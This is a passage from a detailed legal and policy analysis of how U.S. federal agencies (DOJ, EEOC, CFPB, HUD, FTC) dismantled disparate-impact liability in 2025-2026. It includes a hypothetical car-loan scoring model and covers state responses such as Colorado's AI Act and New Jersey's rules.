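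The repeal can stand even if the department loses this argument. An agency may repeal a lawful regulation if it adequately explains why, and the department said each of its reasons would justify the repeal on its own. A challenger would therefore have to defeat the policy reasons as well as the legal ones. The department also said it would have acted even if Trump had never signed the order.

### Constitutional doubt and compliance costs

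In the rule that Bondi signed, the department claims that disparate-impact liability "encourages and, in some cases, requires" the intentional use of race. This constitutional reasoning is close to the order's, but the rule applies it to grant recipients, which must analyze their results by race to know whether they risk liability.

"Requires" fairly describes the deleted affirmative-action clause, which obliged recipients that had discriminated to take corrective measures, but it fits the general effects rule poorly, because a recipient could comply by dropping a policy it could not justify. Recipients still have to look at their results by race, because the department kept a provision under which they should have racial and ethnic data on who benefits from their programs. The department noted that officials and private litigants use such data as possible evidence of intent.

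The department had little data on costs. It had made about 21,600 awards worth $19.6 billion over four years. Its active Title VI investigations and compliance reviews for fiscal years 2020 through 2024 totaled just over 100, and it did not track how many concerned disparate impact alone. To show that few people could have relied on the old rules, it described its enforcement since *Sandoval* as "minimal and sporadic". But if enforcement was that light, ending it would probably save little unless recipients were spending heavily on precautions. The department offered no figures for that spending.

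The Justice Department also argued that the old rules confused funding recipients about when they could consider race. Its example was its own $5 million program from 2022, which funded legal help for crime victims in named racial and ethnic communities. That program openly selected communities by race, so the ban on intentional discrimination could apply to it with or without a disparate-impact rule.

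The department conceded that studying effects can help uncover subtle intentional discrimination, and that the repeal might leave "some problems unaddressed". It considered keeping a narrower form of liability for certain education or housing cases, but concluded that any version would exceed the statute. In a case like Alabama's, someone who complains to the department now has to show that officials chose an English-only exam to exclude people because of their national origin.

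### The decision to skip public comment

The Justice Department published the rule without notice and comment. It relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules and has an exception for matters relating to "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts". Title VI attaches conditions to federal money, so the rule fits the exception's wording well. The department also listed earlier uses of the exception, including a 2020 repeal of a HUD housing rule and a 1988 expansion of a Transportation Department program for minority-owned businesses.

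The NEA (2025), the largest teachers' union in the United States, objected that the public must have a say when a rule has a profound effect on civil rights. That is sensible policy, but the exception covers grant rules regardless of their importance. A more promising legal objection is that a ban on discrimination is not really a rule about grants, even if it applies only to grant recipients. The department's examples do not answer this objection, because they show that agencies have used the exception, not that courts have approved its use for civil rights rules. Public comments might also have supplied some of the cost figures the department lacked.

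*Sandoval* prevents private suits to enforce the old regulations, but not suits claiming that the department repealed them unlawfully. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim by early December 2026.

### Other agencies and dropped cases

The Justice Department, which coordinates Title VI across the government, expected other agencies to follow its repeal with their own. Those agencies' Title VI regulations need the attorney general's approval. Until the other agencies acted, many recipients of federal money would gain little, because an organization funded by several agencies has to meet the strictest agency's terms. The Transportation Department issued its repeal in June 2026, and the Education Department did so in July. These repeals probably matter more to most people than the Justice Department's, since Transportation money pays for highways and bus services, and Education money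 goes to nearly every public school district.

Education officials had already started to undo individual settlements. They withdrew a Biden-era agreement with Rapid City, South Dakota, according to Particle.news' *Justice Department Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Effective Immediately*, a digest of other outlets' reporting. Because the agreement was voluntary, they did not need a judge's permission, which a consent judgment would have required.

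The Justice Department dropped some of its best-known disparate-impact cases before the order. In February 2025, two months before Trump signed it, Bondi had the department drop several employment suits against police and fire departments. These included suits over written tests for firefighters in Durham, North Carolina, and for the Maryland State Police. The department had alleged that the tests screened out Black applicants without measuring fitness for the job. The reviews in Section 6 of the order extended this policy.

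### The EEOC stops pursuing disparate-impact cases

Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII, so the EEOC could not repeal it as the Justice Department had repealed its own rule, but it could stop bringing cases. In June 2025 it asked a federal court to let it drop a suit against Sheetz, a convenience-store chain, over criminal-record checks. The agency had alleged that Sheetz's use of the checks led it to reject Black, Native American and multiracial applicants at higher rates than white ones, but not that the company meant to discriminate.

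That September, the EEOC's leadership told staff to close pending disparate-impact charges by the end of the month. The CHRO Association's *EEOC Moves to Repeal Longstanding Safe Harbor for Voluntary Affirmative Action Plans*, written for heads of human resources, lists the closed investigations among the main changes under Andrea Lucas.

The EEOC set its enforcement policy in its *National Enforcement Plan* (2026). Lucas, the chair, signed the plan on June 4, five days before the Office of Legal Counsel answered her February request for an opinion. Under the plan, the agency will eliminate disparate impact from its investigations "to the maximum degree possible" and "will not commence, develop, or continue to pursue" lawsuits based on it. The plan is stricter on lawsuits than the order, in which Trump told agencies only to deprioritize enforcement.

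The commission did not call disparate-impact liability unconstitutional, and it acknowledged that Congress had added it to Title VII in 1991. Besides citing the order, it said it was putting intentional discrimination first because it considers such discrimination inherently more egregious than an unintended disparity, and because its resources are limited and it receives an average of more than 80,000 charges and 250,000 inquiries a year. This argument is more modest than Trump's. It is also legally safer, because courts seldom second-guess an agency's choice of which cases to bring.

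As policy, the reasons are less convincing. An applicant screened out by a useless test loses the job whether or not the employer meant to exclude anyone, though most people would agree that deliberate exclusion is worse than careless exclusion. A single case about a hiring test can also cover thousands of applicants, which might make it a good use of a small budget. But such cases need statisticians and testing experts, and the commission could reasonably decide that simpler cases help more people, though it did not publish a comparison.

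The plan also gives priority to low-wage workers and people with limited literacy or education, who are the most likely to fail a written test or lack a diploma. An employer that imposes such a requirement without checking whether it matters rarely leaves evidence of a discriminatory motive. The plan applies to age and disability law too, where the constitutional argument about race has little force.

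### The vote on workforce data

On July 21 the commission voted 2-1 to propose ending the EEO-1, an annual form that private employers with at least 100 workers have had to file since 1966. Companies use it to report the sex, race and ethnicity of their employees in 10 broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The proposal would also end similar reports from unions, schools, and state and local governments.

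The EEOC (2026) argued that the form makes employers classify workers by race, so the requirement must survive strict scrutiny. The agency said it would fail because it applies to every large employer, even those that no one has accused of discrimination. It also suggested that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate to avoid an investigation. The agency puts the annual burden at 5.2 million hours and about $273 million, according to the law firm Ogletree.

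Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democrat, voted no. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, quoted her as saying the proposal would take the country back to "a period before the civil rights movement". They also reported that the EEOC has used the data to set priorities and inform some investigations. That use matters because rejected applicants seldom know whom a company hired instead, so hiring discrimination can go on for years without a complaint.

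The constitutional argument would considerably extend existing law. Strict scrutiny cases usually involve the government giving or denying something because of race, while the EEO-1 only counts people. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's position seven months earlier, when it kept its own provision on racial data and called such data useful for proving intent. The EEOC would still request racial data while investigating a particular charge. But its priority is intentional discrimination, including company-wide patterns, and workforce statistics are one of the main ways to find those patterns.

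The worry about pressure on employers has more substance. A company that knows the government will see its totals every year has some reason to manage them, though the evidence that employers do so is thin. Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, urged readers to defend the form before the comment period closed on August 24. The agency had received 1,483 comments by August 12. The law firm Seyfarth reminded employers that the vote only started the rulemaking and that they must keep filing until a final rule ends the requirement. The agency appears not to have issued a final rule by early December.

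### The fate of the Uniform Guidelines

On July 6, 2026, the EEOC rescinded its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, one of two sets of EEOC guidelines that the Office of Legal Counsel had attacked shortly before. Employers whose plans follow the rescinded guidelines can no longer rely on them as a defense.

Rescinding the Uniform Guidelines is taking longer. When Kotagal defended collecting workforce data for disparate-impact purposes at the July meeting, Lucas cited the office's opinion and said the commission expected to address the Guidelines in a later proposal. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service, acted sooner and removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations on July 31. By October the EEOC had sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*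 reported. The EEOC had planned to publish a final version in November, but none appears to have come out by early December.

That rescission would cover the parts that explain how to validate a test. A separate proposal, at an earlier stage, would end the duty to keep records of how selection procedures affect different groups. That duty remains in force for now. The White House's regulatory office renewed its approval of the recordkeeping requirement in June 2026 for another three years, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers. The renewal was routine and began with a notice the Biden administration published in 2024, so it is weak evidence of the present commission's plans.

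Withdrawing the Guidelines would not necessarily help employers. In the warehouse example, a company with good validation evidence would keep its business-necessity defense, which comes from the statute. But it would lose the official method for proving that defense, which courts have long accepted. Ogletree considers it an open question whether judges would continue to apply the same principles. Employers that never validated their tests would have less paperwork but face the same legal risk.

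The commission has also used disparate-impact law to justify its planned withdrawal of 1980 guidelines in which it presumed that English-only rules for employees can violate Title VII. It now objects that, under the 1991 amendments, the worker must first prove that a specific practice causes a disparity. This is a sound reading of subsection (k), but the commission is treating as binding the same provisions that Trump calls wholly inconsistent with the Constitution.

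On October 28 the commission voted 2-1 to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The guidance had warned employers that blanket bans on applicants with criminal records could create disparate-impact liability, the same theory the agency had pursued against Sheetz. In the EEOC's announcement, Lucas said the vote showed a commitment to enforce Title VII within "the limits Congress placed on the EEOC's authority". She had a point, because Congress never gave the agency power to issue binding rules under Title VII, and in 2019 a federal appeals court barred it from treating this guidance as binding on Texas. The announcement also said employers could keep lawful practices they had adopted because of the guidance.

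### What workers can still do

Workers can still sue under Title VII, but the deadlines are short. A rejected applicant usually has 180 days to file the required charge with the EEOC, or 300 days where a state or local agency enforces a similar law, and then 90 days to sue after the EEOC issues its notice. If the EEOC issues that notice without investigating, the worker has only those 90 days to find a lawyer and prepare a case that the government might otherwise have built.

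Private plaintiffs are at a serious disadvantage compared with the EEOC in a disparate-impact case, which depends on data that the employer holds. The EEOC can demand records before anyone sues, and it can seek relief for a large group without asking a judge to certify a class action. A private plaintiff usually has to sue first to get the records, and must win certification to represent other applicants. Successful plaintiffs can recover back pay and legal fees but not compensatory or punitive damages, so a case for one low-paid worker may not attract a lawyer.

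Employers still have reason to prepare for such suits. Ogletree advises them to keep analyzing their workforce data and to retain their validation records, even if the EEOC stops requiring them, because a company may later need those records to prove business necessity.

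## Housing, credit, consumer protection and state laws on automated decisions

The CFPB, HUD and the FTC all went beyond the case reviews that Section 6(b) of the order required, but took different legal positions. The CFPB denies that the credit statute allows disparate-impact claims. HUD accepts that housing law allows them but wants to stop defining how to prove them. The FTC has given up both disparate-impact claims and a wider theory of discrimination that the order did not mention.

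### The CFPB's reading of the credit statute

ECOA covered only sex and marital status when Congress passed it in 1974. Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds in 1976. In 1977 the Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the rules, stated in Regulation B that Congress had intended an effects test like the one in *Griggs*. The CFPB kept that sentence when it took over the regulation in 2011.

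On April 22, 2026, the bureau replaced it with the opposite statement, that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The law firm Orrick (2026) reported that the bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and finalized its proposal largely unchanged. The rule took effect on July 21. The CFPB had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervising lenders or bringing cases, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

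The legal argument in the CFPB's proposal for the rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2025), starts from the wording of other statutes. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims where Congress referred to the results of an action. Title VII covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act covers acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA only makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of a listed trait. The bureau finds no reference to results in that wording or in any closely connected provision.

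The Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities* is awkward for this argument. Section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, also bans discrimination "because of" race and other traits without mentioning results, yet the Court held that it allows disparate-impact claims, citing a 1979 decision about a school-aid law. The CFPB answers that the Court barely explained this holding, and that the ban in the school-aid law came directly after a clause about disproportionate results, so it made sense to read the two alike. ECOA has no such clause. The distinction is reasonable, but a judge might still find it odd for nearly identical words to mean one thing for a mortgage under the Fair Housing Act and another under ECOA.

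The CFPB's opponents have their best evidence in the legislative history. In 1976 a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies could use *Griggs* as a guide and consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The CFPB concedes that a House report also supports this view, but says that neither document can override the statute's text.

The CFPB gave legislative history more weight elsewhere in the same proposal. ECOA permits special purpose credit programs, in which lenders reserve credit for groups that have trouble getting it. The CFPB barred for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies, and tightened the other conditions partly because congressional negotiators had written in 1976 of consumers who would otherwise "effectively be denied credit." The bureau explains the difference by saying that Congress left this provision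 open-ended and told the regulator to set standards. That explanation holds only if "discriminate" has a single clear meaning, which the two sides dispute.

Nearly fifty years of practice also count against the new reading. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) notes that in 1994 the Justice Department, HUD, the FTC and other agencies jointly accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA. In 1995 and 1997 Congress considered bills that would have required proof of intent, but passed neither. This is weak evidence, since bills fail for many reasons. The regulator's earlier reading is better evidence, because it was adopted a year after the 1976 Act and kept until 2026, and even in *Loper Bright* the Supreme Court recognized the traditional respect for early and consistent agency interpretations.

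The complaint's own textual argument is less convincing. The National Fair Housing Alliance reads "on the basis of" as a reference to effects because the phrase appears in *Griggs*. But in *Griggs* the phrase comes from Chief Justice Burger's opinion, not from Title VII, so it is little evidence of what Congress meant by the same words in a credit law.

The CFPB was more careful than Trump about the constitutional question. It wrote that disparate-impact liability might push lenders to balance outcomes by race, but in its proposal it reached "no conclusion" on whether that would be unconstitutional. The textual argument can therefore succeed even if the equal-protection argument fails.

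### Two lawsuits over the credit rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance filed its complaint on May 27 in federal court in Washington, D.C., together with the nonprofit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, that help lenders look for bias. The plaintiffs also object that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments, over Thanksgiving, and that Russell Vought had no lawful authority to run the bureau. The two companies have a financial interest in the old rule and say they have already lost work as lenders cut back on their services. If true, this suggests the new rule is changing what lenders do.

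The plaintiffs did not ask the judge, Beryl Howell, to suspend the rule while the case continues. The last brief is due on January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog that covers the lending industry. Its writers expect the losing side to appeal and think the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit, in Massachusetts. The National Consumer Law Center and the Legal Defense Fund represent them, and the Center announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). No court appears to have ruled on the rule's validity by early December.

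A rejected borrower does not have to wait for either case. ECOA lets individuals sue, and judges need not defer to the bureau's interpretation, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. But the Act also protects lenders that follow a CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender sued over a decision it made after July 21 would almost certainly raise that defense.

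Mortgage lenders gain the least from the CFPB's new rule because the Fair Housing Act still applies to them. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts the largest effects in credit cards, personal loans, car loans and some small-business lending.

### HUD leaves the standard to the courts

After *Inclusive Communities*, HUD could not adopt the CFPB's position. Instead, on January 14, 2026, it proposed to delete its regulation on how to prove and defend against a disparate-impact claim (HUD, 2026). If the proposal becomes final, disparate-impact liability will remain, and judges will decide its limits without a federal rule.

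HUD's main reason is that its interpretation has had no special weight in court since *Loper Bright*. HUD also says its regulation has fallen behind the case law. The regulation's history helps this argument more than HUD acknowledges, because a landlord could reasonably prefer a standard set by the courts to one that changes with the presidency. HUD issued the regulation in 2013 and rewrote it in 2020, but a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the rewrite before it took effect, and HUD restored the 2013 version in 2023.

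Other parts of the defense are weaker. HUD says that its rules presume discrimination when there is "any variance in outcomes", but it explains in the same document that a practice with unequal effects is lawful if the defendant has a sufficient justification. HUD also cut the comment period to 30 days, half its usual minimum, saying that the repeal "does not change any requirements or affect any rights or obligations". If that is right, the repeal cannot save housing providers much. *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (Kelly, 2026), a lawyer's note to clients, advised them to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects.

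In comments on the proposal, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) and other groups replied that the existing regulation correctly states the standard courts apply, and that HUD is taking part in an illegal attempt to eliminate disparate impact. It is hard to show that the repeal alone is illegal, because the Fair Housing Act does not clearly require HUD to keep a regulation on this subject.

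The objection is stronger for HUD's own casework. HUD investigates tenants' complaints for free, but it has announced that it will prioritize claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. Someone turned away under a landlord's blanket rule on old criminal records can still sue within two years, but may have to find a lawyer and pay for statistics that HUD might have gathered. HUD appears not to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

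### The FTC reopens three settlements

After its review, the FTC issued a policy statement on August 7, 2026, saying that it will no longer bring disparate-impact claims. It says that neither ECOA nor Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, gives it the power to do so. In the announcement, which Compliance Alliance reprinted as *FTC Ditches 'Disparate Impact'* (2026), chairman Andrew Ferguson called such claims "nearly impossible to square with our colorblind Constitution". The FTC also argued that "almost any conceivable policy or practice affects different groups differently", so Congress would have granted such sweeping authority explicitly if it had wanted the agency to have it.

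That reasoning fits Section 5 better than ECOA, because only ECOA mentions race and other protected traits. The FTC was also among the agencies that accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA in 1994. Ferguson said the commission "never had authority" to impose this liability, but he could have stopped bringing cases without settling that question by citing limited resources, as the EEOC did.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has also examined whether ECOA covers disparate impact, in an opinion that discusses the FTC's role in enforcing the Act. The office stresses that disparate-impact liability "is not the default interpretation of antidiscrimination statutes". The CFPB makes a similar argument.

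The commission also changed the terms of three settlements in car sales. MyChesCo's *FTC Rejects Disparate-Impact Claims Under Consumer Law* names the parties as Napleton, Passport Auto Group and a person formerly associated with Coulter Motor Company. In the 2022 Passport case, the FTC had alleged that the dealer charged Black and Latino customers more in fees and interest on average.

Under President Biden, the FTC treated discrimination as an "unfair" practice under Section 5, whether or not credit was involved. The commission's statement also abandons that theory, as Consumer Finance Monitor noted, and this less prominent change may have wider effects. The FTC will still pursue intentional discrimination under ECOA, but that Act covers only credit. A shop that deliberately charged customers different cash prices by race would fall outside it, though other civil rights laws might apply.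 Trump's order does not object to pursuing intentional discrimination, so this change goes further than the order required.

### A scoring model that nobody meant to be unfair

These changes matter especially for automated decisions. Suppose a company that makes car loans uses a machine-learning model trained on the repayment records of past customers. Among hundreds of inputs, the model gives weight to how often an applicant has changed address. Nobody at the company chose that weight, and nobody considered race. An analyst then finds that a version without the address history predicts repayment almost as well:

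| | Model in use | Version without address history |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 1,400 of 2,000 (70%) | 1,380 of 2,000 (69%) |
| Black applicants approved | 490 of 1,000 (49%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Expected defaults among approved borrowers | 4.0% | 4.1% |

Under the old Regulation B, the lender would have needed a legitimate business reason for using the first model, and could have lost if another model served that purpose about as well with a smaller gap. The lender could have argued that the extra defaults matter, but with a difference of 0.1 percentage points and more loans made overall, that case would have been hard to win.

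Under the new rule, the lender is liable only if address history is a stand-in for race "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". The lender had no such intention, so a rejected applicant is unlikely to find evidence of it. Even if the lender reads the analyst's report and keeps the first model, that may not prove intent, because the Supreme Court has held in constitutional cases since 1979 that knowing about an unequal effect is different from intending it.

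The applicant would also struggle to discover the gap. Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race on a car loan, so analysts have to estimate it from names and addresses, using records that only the lender has. If the lender never runs the comparison, a plaintiff will have no report of the gap to find.

If the lender chose address history because it tracks race, that would still be unlawful, and the applicant would have a disparate-treatment claim. National Mortgage Professional's *Marketing AI Is Where The Fair-Housing Bodies Are Buried* likewise warns that the new rule does not protect a lender that deliberately uses a stand-in for race to choose its target audience in advertising software.

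Critics of the CFPB's rule worry most about unintentional discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance argues that models can "bake in" past discrimination because they learn from records shaped by it. The Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2026) listed automated underwriting among the seemingly neutral practices that the effects test used to cover. Burrows, the former EEOC chair, made a similar argument about hiring software, to which Title VII's three-step test still applies.

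The CFPB responds that the old test could keep better models off the market because lenders may avoid "innovative and/or cost-reducing policies" when they are unsure how those policies will affect protected groups. Machine learning strengthens this concern. An engineer can build thousands of models with nearly the same accuracy, and one of them will usually have a smaller racial gap than the one in use, so a careful lender might never know when it had searched enough. If it gives up and returns to a cruder credit score, it could reject people with short credit histories whom a newer model would have approved.

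Because so many models are available, a fairer one is also easy to find, as in the car-loan example, and the test under the old rule was only whether the lender could *reasonably* achieve its purpose another way. The bureau could have kept the test and specified how much searching is enough.

Some evidence also suggests that lenders can use new models under the effects test. In 2019 the CFPB reported that a model from the online lender Upstart would approve 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average rates 16% lower, with no disparities that called for further review. But Upstart supplied those results, and it had a letter from the bureau that reduced its legal risk. Lenders without such a letter may have been more cautious. The National Fair Housing Alliance says the CFPB relied on "conclusory assertions and speculation" to justify the new rule. The bureau's best reply would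 have been examples of good models that lenders had abandoned.

A lender that wants to switch to the fairer model now has a different worry, because the Office of Legal Counsel objects even to neutral changes made to achieve racial balance. The lender would be safest recording that it dropped address history because the input added almost nothing to accuracy, which is true in this example.

### Federal action against state laws

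The Justice Department appears not to have published the general assessment of state disparate-impact laws that Section 7(a) of the order called for, but it has used the constitutional argument against Colorado.

Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" when they used AI in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. The definition covered unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. In December 2025 Trump signed a separate executive order on state AI laws, singling out Colorado's as one that might force models to produce false results. He told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge such laws in court.

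In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over the Act, and the Justice Department joined the case. The department argued that the law violated equal protection because it would require companies to manage outcomes by race and because it exempted uses of AI meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. In May, before the Act took effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law focused on notice, explanations and human review. The department thus got much of what it wanted without a ruling on its constitutional claim.

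The exemption was the easiest part of the Act to attack, because it allowed some deliberate uses of race and a judge could have struck it down without deciding whether a state may forbid unjustified effects. The complaint about false results is less persuasive for a lender. A prediction that someone will default can be wrong, but approving a loan is a decision, and the car-loan company would not be saying anything false by choosing the second model. The complaint would be stronger against a state that made lenders change a person's predicted risk because of race.

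Preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, is less promising. Title VII, the Fair Housing Act and ECOA all allow states to give people more protection. Title VII displaces a state law only if that law requires or permits something Title VII forbids. The department would therefore have to show that avoiding disparate impact means discriminating on purpose, which depends on the disputed claim about racial balancing. A president's statement of policy in an executive order does not override state law.

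HUD wrote that its proposal would not preempt state law, and the FTC wrote the same of its policy statement. But the FTC warned that obeying state law will not necessarily protect a company from an FTC case, which could matter if the commission treats efforts to reduce bias in AI as deceptive. In *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, the advocacy group Free Press opposes a separate FTC proposal on AI bias mitigation and describes it as part of the administration's campaign against diversity programs.

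### The states respond

State officials responded quickly as federal agencies pulled back from disparate-impact enforcement. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may still break state law, as Greenberg Traurig reported. Twenty-one state attorneys general had opposed the rule during the comment period.

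In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed, binding rules on disparate impact under the state's anti-discrimination law. The rules cover employment, housing, lending and other areas, and directly address automated hiring tools. A New Jersey resident rejected by the car-loan model could use them even if the CFPB wins both lawsuits.

Fourteen attorneys general, including those of Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois, relied on existing law instead in joint guidance published on September 17, 2026. They say that neither the president nor federal agencies can use executive orders or memoranda to change the protections in federal or state statutes. That is correct, but it does not answer the CFPB's claim that ECOA never contained protection against disparate impact. The attorneys general also recommend that organizations collect data to check that their practices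 are fair, two months after the EEOC voted to propose ending its own collection of workforce data.

The guidance creates no new obligations, and the fourteen offices that signed it keep their discretion over which cases to bring. Neither New Jersey nor Colorado signed. The guidance's value depends on whether those offices have the staff and statisticians to replace federal investigators, and on whether companies believe the offices will sue. For now, a lender that operates nationally still has reason to test its models, because a loan that raises no disparate-impact issue for the CFPB may still break the law in New York or New Jersey.
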